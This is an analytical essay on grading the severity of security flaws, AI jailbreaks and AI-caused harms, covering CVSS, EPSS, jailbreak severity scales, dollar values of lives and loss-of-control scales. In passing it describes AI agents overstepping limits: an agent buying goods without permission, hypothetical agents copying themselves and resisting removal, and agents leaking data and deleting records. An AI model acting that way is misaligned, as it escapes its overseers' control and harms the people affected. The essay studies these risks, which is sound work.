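Researchers published about 40,000 new security flaws in 2024, and no large organisation can fix all of its flaws at once. Most organisations decide where to start using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 and is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. AI companies have begun to adapt this system to failures of their own safeguards. Their versions start with what an attacker is able to do, which CVSS mostly leaves out.

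### How a flaw gets its number

Version 3.1 of CVSS, from 2019, has three groups of measures. Base measures describe the flaw itself and are meant to stay the same over time. Temporal measures cover things that change, such as whether working attack code is in circulation. Environmental measures let a system's owner adjust the score, so that a flaw in a hospital's records system can score higher than the same flaw on a test server. The scores people quote are usually base scores.

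Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging program Log4j, let outsiders run commands on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021.

| Base measure | Log4Shell's rating | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Complexity of the attack | low | 0.77 |
| Account or privileges needed | none | 0.85 |
| Help needed from a user | none | 0.85 |
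| Scope: whether the harm reaches beyond the flawed component | yes | selects the formula |
| Loss of confidentiality (secrets exposed) | high | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (data altered) | high | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability (systems stopped) | high | 0.56 |

Multiplying the first four values together and then by 8.22 gives an exploitability score of 3.9. The three losses combine into *L* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.915. If the harm had stayed within the flawed component, the impact score would be 6.42 × *L*, or 5.9, and the total would be 9.8. Because it didn't, a different formula applies:

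impact = 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)¹⁵

This gives 6.0. Adding exploitability and multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.7, which is above the maximum, so Log4Shell's score is capped at 10.0. That is in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0. High starts at 7.0 and Medium at 4.0.

This is a grade of potential severity, since it applies before anyone has exploited the flaw. It is not tied to a sum of money, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre's categories are, and it is the same whether the flaw is on a bank's server or a hobbyist's.

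### Insulin pumps and the measure called Scope

Confidentiality, integrity and availability suit office computers, where the worst result is usually lost or stolen data, much better than they suit machines attached to people. If a flaw lets somebody within radio range change the dose settings on an insulin pump, and does nothing else, its base score is 6.5, or Medium. A flaw that lets somebody nearby change all the settings on a hotel television gets the same score. Both flaws cause a complete loss of integrity, and CVSS has no base metric to reflect that the pump flaw could kill the patient.

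The pump example is realistic. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients that someone nearby could wirelessly change the insulin delivery of certain Medtronic pumps. The following year it endorsed a guide by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, on applying CVSS to medical devices. The same difficulty arises with availability in industrial machinery. If a controller stops, an office may lose an afternoon's work, but a tank in a chemical plant may burst.

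Version 3 added Scope in 2015 to reflect harm that spreads beyond the flawed component, such as when a program breaks out of a virtual machine into the computer running it. Scorers often disagreed about where one component ended and another began. Version 4, from November 2023, replaced Scope with two sets of ratings, one for the vulnerable system and one for any other systems affected.

Version 4's base score still leaves out bodily harm, but the system covers safety in two other places. A manufacturer can attach a label saying that a flaw could injure people, which doesn't change the score. An owner can record a danger to people among the environmental measures, which can raise the score. Both use a threshold of roughly a serious injury to one person, and neither has further levels for one death or a hundred.

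The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) defined its units of harm without reference to anyone's capabilities, but they still went out of date because software had gained control of pumps and valves. Leaving capabilities out of a scale doesn't protect it from new affordances if it measures harm as damage to data.

### The critique from Carnegie Mellon

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), the best-known case against CVSS, Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that nobody had justified the formula. Scorers choose between words such as "low" and "high", and the formula turns these into 0.77 and 0.44 and does arithmetic on them, which is the mistake Stevens described with ordinal scales. The formula also uses a fifteenth power, and it is hard to think of a reason why harm would depend on one.

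FIRST built version 4 differently, by sorting about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. Experts then compared examples from the groups to rank them by severity. This is an improvement, since a reader at least knows the ranking comes from expert judgement, but someone still had to decide how far apart the groups should be on a scale from 0 to 10.

Spring and colleagues also objected that people use CVSS as if it measured risk. Under payment card industry rules, a company fails its security scan if any flaw scores 4.0 or more, with few exceptions. In 2019 the US government told civilian agencies to fix Critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days and High ones within 30. In guidance from the same year, FIRST stresses that CVSS measures severity and not risk. But FIRST is partly responsible for the confusion, because CVSS scores go up when an attack is easier,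 so they partly reflect likelihood.

Scorers also disagree considerably. Spring and colleagues cited research in which more than half of the participants were not consistently accurate to within four points, a gap wide enough to separate Medium from Critical. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 participants to rate the same flaws again. Of those 59, 68% changed their severity ratings. The flaws were of common types and the raters were CVSS users, so inexperience is unlikely to fully explain the inconsistency.

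The institute's own alternative uses decision trees instead of a numerical score. The branches depend on whether attackers are already using the flaw, how exposed the system is and whether people could get hurt, and each path ends in an instruction, such as to fix the flaw immediately or wait for the next scheduled update.

### Estimating the probability separately

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. It does not measure severity. Its statistical model is trained on records of past attacks and produces new estimates every day.

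FIRST compared the two systems on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. Over the next 30 days, it saw attackers use about 3,900 of them.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws fixed | Share of the work spent on attacked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7.0 or more | about 80,000 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | about 3,700 | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule takes less than a twentieth of the work, but misses over a third of the flaws that attackers used. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the missed flaws could do, which EPSS doesn't estimate. Multiplying the EPSS and CVSS scores doesn't give expected harm, because a CVSS score of 10 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 5, and both scores already reflect how easy the attack is.

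### When AI makes attacks cheaper

Suppose an attack on an obscure accounting program would earn a criminal $5,000 but takes $20,000 of an expert's time, so nobody attempts it. If an AI agent can do the work for $500, the attack becomes profitable. As a measure of severity, the base score rightly stays the same, because the flaw and the damage to each victim haven't changed. But a company that fixes only flaws scoring 7.0 or above will leave this one open just as criminals become interested in it.

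The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading AI model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network unaided. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity consulting, and its report measures what models can do rather than what attacks cost. Still, the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's tests of Astra offer similar evidence.

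Attackers' abilities affect a base score in one place. In version 3.1, an attack has high complexity if the attacker can't succeed at will and has to put in measurable effort. High complexity lowers the score of a flaw that would otherwise be 9.8 (Critical) to 8.1 (High). This reduction makes less sense once a machine can supply the effort. AI can also combine flaws, as Astra did in an operating system. FIRST's guidance lets analysts score such a chain as a whole, but public databases mostly list flaws one at a time, so a route to complete control may appear only as three separate Medium scores.

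EPSS estimates are updated daily, so they can reflect attacks becoming easier, but only after enough of those attacks appear in the data. Neither system covers a flaw that an AI model finds and uses before anyone has published it, because there is no entry to score.

### Grading failures of AI safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards should prevent. CVSS is a poor fit for most jailbreaks. A chatbot may explain how to make a weapon without exposing secret data, altering files or stopping a computer. With all three losses rated "none", the base score is zero.

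AI companies and researchers have no common way to agree on how severe a jailbreak is. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that even with those contacts, developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that because jailbreaks will never be eliminated, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first.

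In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades a jailbreak by its scope, how easy it is to deploy and the capability an attacker gains (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic, a member of the Forum, had published an early draft of a similar scale for cybersecurity earlier that year, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. Anthropic's draft shows how such grading can work, though the Forum's rules may differ in detail.

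Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds them up:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Output that only an expert could separate from the model's mistakes scores lower.
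- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique helps with. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find scores zero.

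Assessors may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or if the developer has no quick fix.

Adding the four scores would be reasonable if a point on any of them multiplied the danger by about the same amount, because the scores would then work like logarithms, and adding logarithms is a way of multiplying. Nobody has shown that this holds, so Spring and colleagues' complaint about the CVSS formula applies here as well. Their other complaint also applies, because a jailbreak's level can go up when somebody posts it online, even though the worst an attacker could do with it hasn't changed. The "severity" in the scale's name is therefore closer to risk.

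### Why these scales start from capability

Companies add safeguards when a model reaches what the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls an "enabling capability threshold". If a safeguard is meant to withhold a capability, the capability it lets through is a natural measure of how badly it failed. This measure is also available on the day somebody reports the jailbreak, unlike a count of victims.

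Without its measure of capability gain, Anthropic's scale would give high scores to trivial jailbreaks. A trick that makes a chatbot swear, works on every subject, takes no skill and is widely shared online would score high on breadth, ease and discoverability. It gets CJS-0 only because assessors stop once they find that capability gain is zero.

A scale could measure expected harm in lives or dollars instead of capability gain, but someone would then have to make an estimate like Anterola and colleagues' for each new jailbreak, probably within days.

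A scale for AI safeguards can instead grade an attack by the worst action the agent actually took, as *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* does. A program can assign the level by applying fixed rules to the agent's activity logs, without testing what the model can do. In one set of tests, a defence stopped every attack by the usual yes-or-no measure but still let an agent take an action outside its permitted area. AI models used as judges mostly agreed with the fixed rules, but they were all weak at spotting chains of actions that get worse step by step, such as sending private material to an outsider and then deleting the record of it.

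This suits a company comparing defences, but it can make a weak model look safer than it is. An agent that falls for every attack and then bungles the harmful task will get a lower grade than a competent agent that falls for one in ten. It also doesn't help with a jailbreak that has been reported but never used.

### Comparing one model with another

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of scoring, including other companies' models. If one jailbreak works on two models, and the weaker model finds only flaws that any free scanner would find, the jailbreak is CJS-0 on that model and may be much higher on the stronger one. The level therefore depends on the technique, the model and the date. Anthropic applies the same principle to its safeguards, which try to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It considers it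 beneficial to let the model find the rest so that people can fix them.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects it, even though the model does the same thing in both cases. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10.0 because it describes the effect on an unpatched server. Both ratings are correct, but they measure different things and can't be compared on a single severity scale.

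A moving baseline allows a fair comparison of two models scored in the same week, but it makes comparisons between years misleading because levels fall as rival models catch up. The same would happen under Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack. OpenAI's fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, avoids this drift but will eventually make almost any jailbreak look serious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common industry approach. A partial remedy would be to publish two levels for each jailbreak, one against today's tools and one against those of a fixed year.

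Booz Allen argues that cyber risk increasingly depends on the whole system, including the software around a model, its tools and how much it can do on its own. The same jailbreak of the same model might give an attacker some useful text in a chat window, but a completed intrusion if the model can run commands on a networked computer. To compare two companies' levels, an assessor would have to hold these features of the system constant, as well as the date.

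## Whether units of harm stay comparable as AI agents gain new ways to act

Software scores had to change once programs controlled insulin pumps, and jailbreak levels change whenever a rival's model improves. Deaths and dollars look much more durable. The argument for relying on them is short:

1. A death or a lost dollar means the same whatever caused it.
2. A severity scale made only of such units is therefore unaffected when AI agents gain new affordances.
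3. So nobody has to revise the scale as agents change.

The opening premise is hard to deny, since a patient's death is the same loss whether an agent altered the prescription or a nurse misread it. But the conclusion also requires that deaths and dollars fit on one scale, that they cover the harms agents cause, and that equal losses mean equally serious events.

### What agents can reach

AI agents are quickly gaining new ways to act through tools, which are pieces of software that let them do things like read a calendar or send a payment. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers about 177,000 public tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that let an agent change something, instead of only reading or analysing it, rose from 24% of downloads to 65%. The number of tool packages that can make payments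 grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of these handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

Agents also help write the tools. AISI found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new packages in January 2025 and 55% in January 2026. The download figures don't measure harm, and 90% of the downloads were for software and other IT work, so they are better evidence of what agents could do than of what they have done.

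More tools can make an agent more dangerous even if its model stays the same. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues separate three meanings of capability in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could get for itself. For example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find a calculator.

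New affordances don't change an AI system's absolute capabilities, but they expand its contextual capabilities (what it can do with the affordances it has now) and its reachable capabilities (what it could do by gaining more), so the potential harm grows. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the system isn't trained further.

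The second premise holds for realised severity. A $5,000 loss is the same size whether or not the agent caused it with a new payment tool, so the scale needs no new wording. But an assessor who graded the agent's potential severity before it had the tool has to grade it again, considering the accounts the agent could get into as well as the ones it has been given.

### How many dollars make a death

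Most scales that measure harm in both money and casualties set a limit in each unit for the same severity level. Dividing the money limit by the casualty limit gives an implied price per casualty.

| Limits | Money | Casualties | Dollars per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at its lowest reading | $200 billion | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $100 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 billion | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $20 million |
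| MIL-STD-882E, top category | $10 million | 1 death or permanent total disability | $10 million |
| MIT FutureTech's survey, top level | $100 billion | 1 million deaths | $100,000 |

The highest price is a thousand times the lowest. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the two limits in each row are alternatives and no one stated an exchange rate between them. California's legislators may simply have thought that either 50 casualties or $1 billion was enough to worry about.

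The ratio of dollars to deaths matters when comparing events measured in different units. Suppose one AI accident kills 100 people and another destroys $5 billion of property. If each death is valued at $20 million, the deaths come to $2 billion and the property loss is worse, but at $100 million each they come to $10 billion and the deaths are worse. The ranking changes at $50 million a death, and facts about the AI systems don't help to decide which value to use.

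American regulators do have declared exchange rates between deaths and dollars, which they call the value of a statistical life. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a reduction in risk that prevents one death among them, on average, over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life. It isn't the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

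The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. The health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The ratios for SB 53 and the military standard fall within that range. OpenAI's ratio is almost five times the upper limit, and the survey's is about one sixty-sixth of the lower limit.

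At the health department's central value, 2,000 deaths are worth about $28 billion, so OpenAI's financial limit is roughly seven times as high as its casualty limit. Someone who thinks governments value lives too low might approve of this ratio. The survey's ratio is harder to defend, because it equates a million deaths with a financial loss that the official values would equate with about 7,000 deaths.

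### Exchange rates that move

The official dollar value of a death changes over time. The US Department of Transportation put it at $9.1 million for 2012, the year the military standard set its $10 million limit. The value has since risen by 56% because prices and real incomes went up. The military limit would have to be about $15.6 million today to keep the same ratio to the value of a death.

Limits set in dollars can easily be adjusted for inflation. A 1995 law requires US agencies to analyse rules that may cost more than $100 million in a year, and officials adjust that figure annually. Kearsley puts it at $193 million now. If prices rose as much over the next 30 years, an unadjusted limit of $1 billion would be worth about $520 million in today's money, while a limit of 50 people would be unaffected.

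Income is a more interesting problem because AI may affect it. The health department assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to real earnings, which it expects to grow by about 1.1% a year. If AI doubled real earnings, the same method would double that value, and an accident that killed 100 people would rank higher relative to one that destroyed a factory. The exchange rate between lives and money would then depend on AI's effect on the economy, though still not on any specific capability.

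The rate also changes with politics. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by new limits on fine particles and ozone, saying its past estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. The commission withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026, citing weak supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation, among other reasons (CPSC, 2026). If a faulty AI toy killed ten children, the commission's analysis could have valued their lives at up to about $260 million before the withdrawal and about half that afterward.

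Public health researchers avoid some of this by counting time instead of money. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost. To calculate DALYs, researchers multiply the years people live with an illness or injury by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early.

Suppose an agent's dosing error kills a 40-year-old American who could have expected to live another 40.7 years. The loss is 40.7 DALYs. A different error leaves ten people with nerve damage for 30 years, and their condition has a disability weight of 0.2. The loss is 10 × 30 × 0.2, or 60 DALYs, so the second error did more harm by this measure, even though it killed nobody. Harms can't be compared this way under SB 53, because it counts a death and a serious injury as one casualty each.

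DALYs would grade bodily harm better, and their weights don't depend on what caused an injury. But somebody has to choose a weight for every condition, and a breakdown after months of dependence on a chatbot may not match any condition on the list. DALYs also leave out harm to property, rights and elections. The health department values a related unit, the quality-adjusted life year, at $726,000, but it derives that figure from the value of a statistical life, so the figure is open to the same disputes.

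### Harms that neither unit counts

A country could let AI systems run its tax office, courts and power grid, and after some years nobody might be able to overrule or replace them. If no one had died and the economy was growing, the harm would be zero on a scale measured in deaths and dollars. Many people would still call it one of the worst things AI could do to a country.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to grade losses of control. The team, from Apollo Research, which studies and tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reviewed 130 works on the dangers of AI. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of a system, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the harm. From these they derived three degrees. A Deviation does limited harm and is easy to stop. Bounded loss of control does great damage,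 but people can eventually contain it. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion. It comes from a US government assessment in 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that for inflation. They also convert every cost into a score:

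score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each extra point means about 40% more damage, and the $1.4 billion line is at 62.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An email assistant gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| An AI security system locks people out of hospitals, ports and banks across the US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
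| An engineered pandemic kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The pandemic estimate values each life at $50,000, a figure from Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophes. The cost assigned to extinction is the average of Posner's estimate, which uses the same value per life, and the world's total wealth. The health department's value for a life is 282 times higher. The $50,000 figure has odd effects at the bottom of the scale, where it takes 28,000 deaths to reach the $1.4 billion threshold. An AI system that killed 20,000 people and caused no other damage would count as a Deviation. At the health department's value, about 100 deaths would cross the threshold.

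Stix and colleagues surely don't intend this. They describe their boundaries as inexact, acknowledge that cost may be an imperfect measure, and suggest that later researchers try health or wellbeing instead. But the example shows how much an exchange rate can matter on a scale that seems to use only one unit.

Persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, is the larger problem. It is meant to be graded separately from severity, but for lack of better data, both grades use the same cost estimate, so a scenario can't score high on one and low on the other. Suppose an agent copies itself onto servers around the world, resists every attempt to remove it and then does nothing. Because it has cost almost nothing, the graph would put it near the bottom on both measures, even though it may be there permanently.

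Money is a poor measure of permanence because economists usually discount future losses. The health department uses rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 3%, a loss of $1 billion every year forever is worth about $33 billion today, while the same loss for only 50 years is worth about $26 billion. At 7%, the two present values differ by less than 4%. Discounting is reasonable for comparing bridges, but it makes a country that never regains control of its courts look only slightly worse off than one that regains it after 50 years.

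Stix and colleagues leave the disempowerment of humanity out of their report because it is so uncertain. Two of their 12 scenarios come from works about disempowerment, by Dung and by Carlsmith. Dung considered extinction its most likely form and Carlsmith called extinction one salient route to it, but Stix and colleagues count both scenarios as extinction. Their scale therefore does not cover a future in which humanity survives without any say over what happens to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes another reason such harm is hard to grade, which is that it may arise from many people, organisations and AI systems acting on one another. Fixing any single one would not have prevented the harm, and, as with lost jobs, there may be no incident to grade.

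### A unit for lost control

A unit for these harms could still avoid mentioning capabilities. It might multiply the number of people a decision affects by the length of time nobody can overrule it. A town of 20,000 that can't change the settings of its AI-run waterworks for two weeks would lose about 770 person-years of control. A country of ten million that can't overrule its AI-run courts for ten years would lose 100 million. The unit describes what people can no longer do, so the figure for the courts would be the same if a military junta had taken them over.

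It would need weights, since losing a say over the courts is worse than losing a say over the street lights. Choosing them would be at least as contentious as pricing a life. The person-years can be counted only after people regain control. Until then, an assessor has to estimate how long people will need to remove the AI system. In the scenario about hospitals and ports, engineers take the affected systems offline, but recovery is slow because the AI has embedded itself in backups and in the machines' built-in software. The time recovery takes depends on how well the AI can resist removal, which is a capability.

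Existing definitions have the same feature. The International AI Safety Report requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control", which depends on the system as well as on the people. The EU's Code of Practice sets a much lower threshold, covering people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. In 2025, a reporter asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without permission. On a literal reading of the Code, that was a loss of control. Stix and colleagues use their dollar limit to exclude such cases, and it works very well here.

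They recommend safeguards based on a system's affordances (where people deploy it, what it can reach and what it has permission to do) instead of its capabilities, because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a system escape control or how much of each it would need. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, similarly want New York to consider autonomy, deployment context and tool use, because the amount of computation used in training doesn't indicate which tools an agent has. Both proposals address how much risk to allow, but neither provides a way to measure how bad it would be to lose control.

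### The same loss from a hacker and from copied agents

Even where dollars cover all the harm, two equal losses may not seem equally serious. Suppose a hacker spends six weeks breaking into a car parts supplier, costs it $2 million and goes to prison. An AI agent then breaks into another supplier and also costs it $2 million. By the next morning, 1,000 copies of the agent are attacking 1,000 other firms that use the same software. If one in ten attacks succeeds at the same cost, the further losses come to $200 million. Shah and colleagues make the general point that automating human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could lead to results qualitatively beyond what people achieve.

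A defender of harm-only scales can reasonably reply that the second break-in was no more severe than the first, since each cost $2 million. The two differ in the chance of further break-ins, which is part of likelihood rather than severity. Raising the severity of the agent's break-in because more might follow, and then multiplying by the probability that more will follow, would count the same danger twice. Repetition isn't unique to AI either, since human criminals sell their methods to each other.

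The reply is correct about realised severity. It also fits the definitions in ordinary risk assessment, and a scale that ignored it would have the same confusion as CVSS, in which easier attacks score as more severe. But the reply depends on a clear boundary between events, and copied agents blur that boundary. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. According to Matias and Zhang, this worm changes its strategy as it moves between devices. If a worm like that infects 10,000 computers and does $500 of damage to each, the result could be counted as 10,000 trivial events or one $5 million event. A rule that groups the infections makes severity depend on the ability to spread, because the total is larger.

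If severity leaves out repetition, as the reply proposes, the two $2 million break-ins get the same level, and a regulator who uses severity alone to decide what to investigate will treat them alike. To do better, the regulator needs a separate estimate of likelihood, and for a new kind of agent that estimate will rest on its capabilities and affordances. The severity scale can leave out capabilities because another part of the assessment covers them.

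### When the same number means different things

Psychologists say a questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores are comparable between groups. For example, two children with equal mental health difficulties should get equal scores on a questionnaire meant to measure those difficulties, whatever their ethnicity or family income. If one group reads the questions differently, a gap in average scores may not reflect a real difference in the children's difficulties.

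In the simplest version, each answer depends on the hidden quantity that researchers want to measure:

answer = *a* + *b* × hidden quantity

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same questions to measure the quantity in every group. Metric invariance also requires *b* to be the same, so that a one-unit increase in the hidden quantity changes the expected answer by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance requires *a* to be the same as well. For severity levels, the useful definition of scalar invariance is the one in *Measurement invariance of the strengths and difficulties questionnaire*, which requires the thresholds between answers to be equal across groups.

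If deaths and dollars are themselves the harm, they aren't measuring a hidden quantity, so the test isn't relevant. But people often use an early loss figure as a sign of how serious an incident will turn out to be. Then the test applies, and the two groups it compares are incidents caused by people and incidents caused by agents.

Configural invariance fails if agents cause harms that the scale doesn't cover, such as lasting loss of control. Metric invariance could fail even for money. Suppose a regulator grades break-ins by the losses recorded in the first week. When a person is responsible, first-week losses might be half of the eventual loss, so *b* is 0.5. When an agent leaves copies of itself behind, first-week losses might be only a tenth. A recorded loss of $1 million would then mean an eventual loss of $2 million in the first case and $10 million in the second. A regulator who gave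 the two incidents the same level would be treating losses that differ by a factor of five as equal, even though both recorded figures were accurate.

Scalar invariance could also fail because of how companies count costs. If they routinely included the cost of a model safety review in the losses from agent incidents, but included no similar cost for human incidents, small agent incidents would look worse than equally harmful human ones.

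These numbers are invented because nobody has the real ones. Psychologists test for invariance by forcing *b* to be equal across groups and checking whether the statistical model still fits the data. This takes large samples, and there have been far too few serious agent incidents to supply them. A regulator could start collecting the data now by recording each incident's losses after a week and again after a year, along with whether a person or an agent was responsible. It wouldn't have to test any AI model's abilities. If the ratio between the two loss figures were similar for people and agents, the regulator could keep using one set of dollar thresholds for both.
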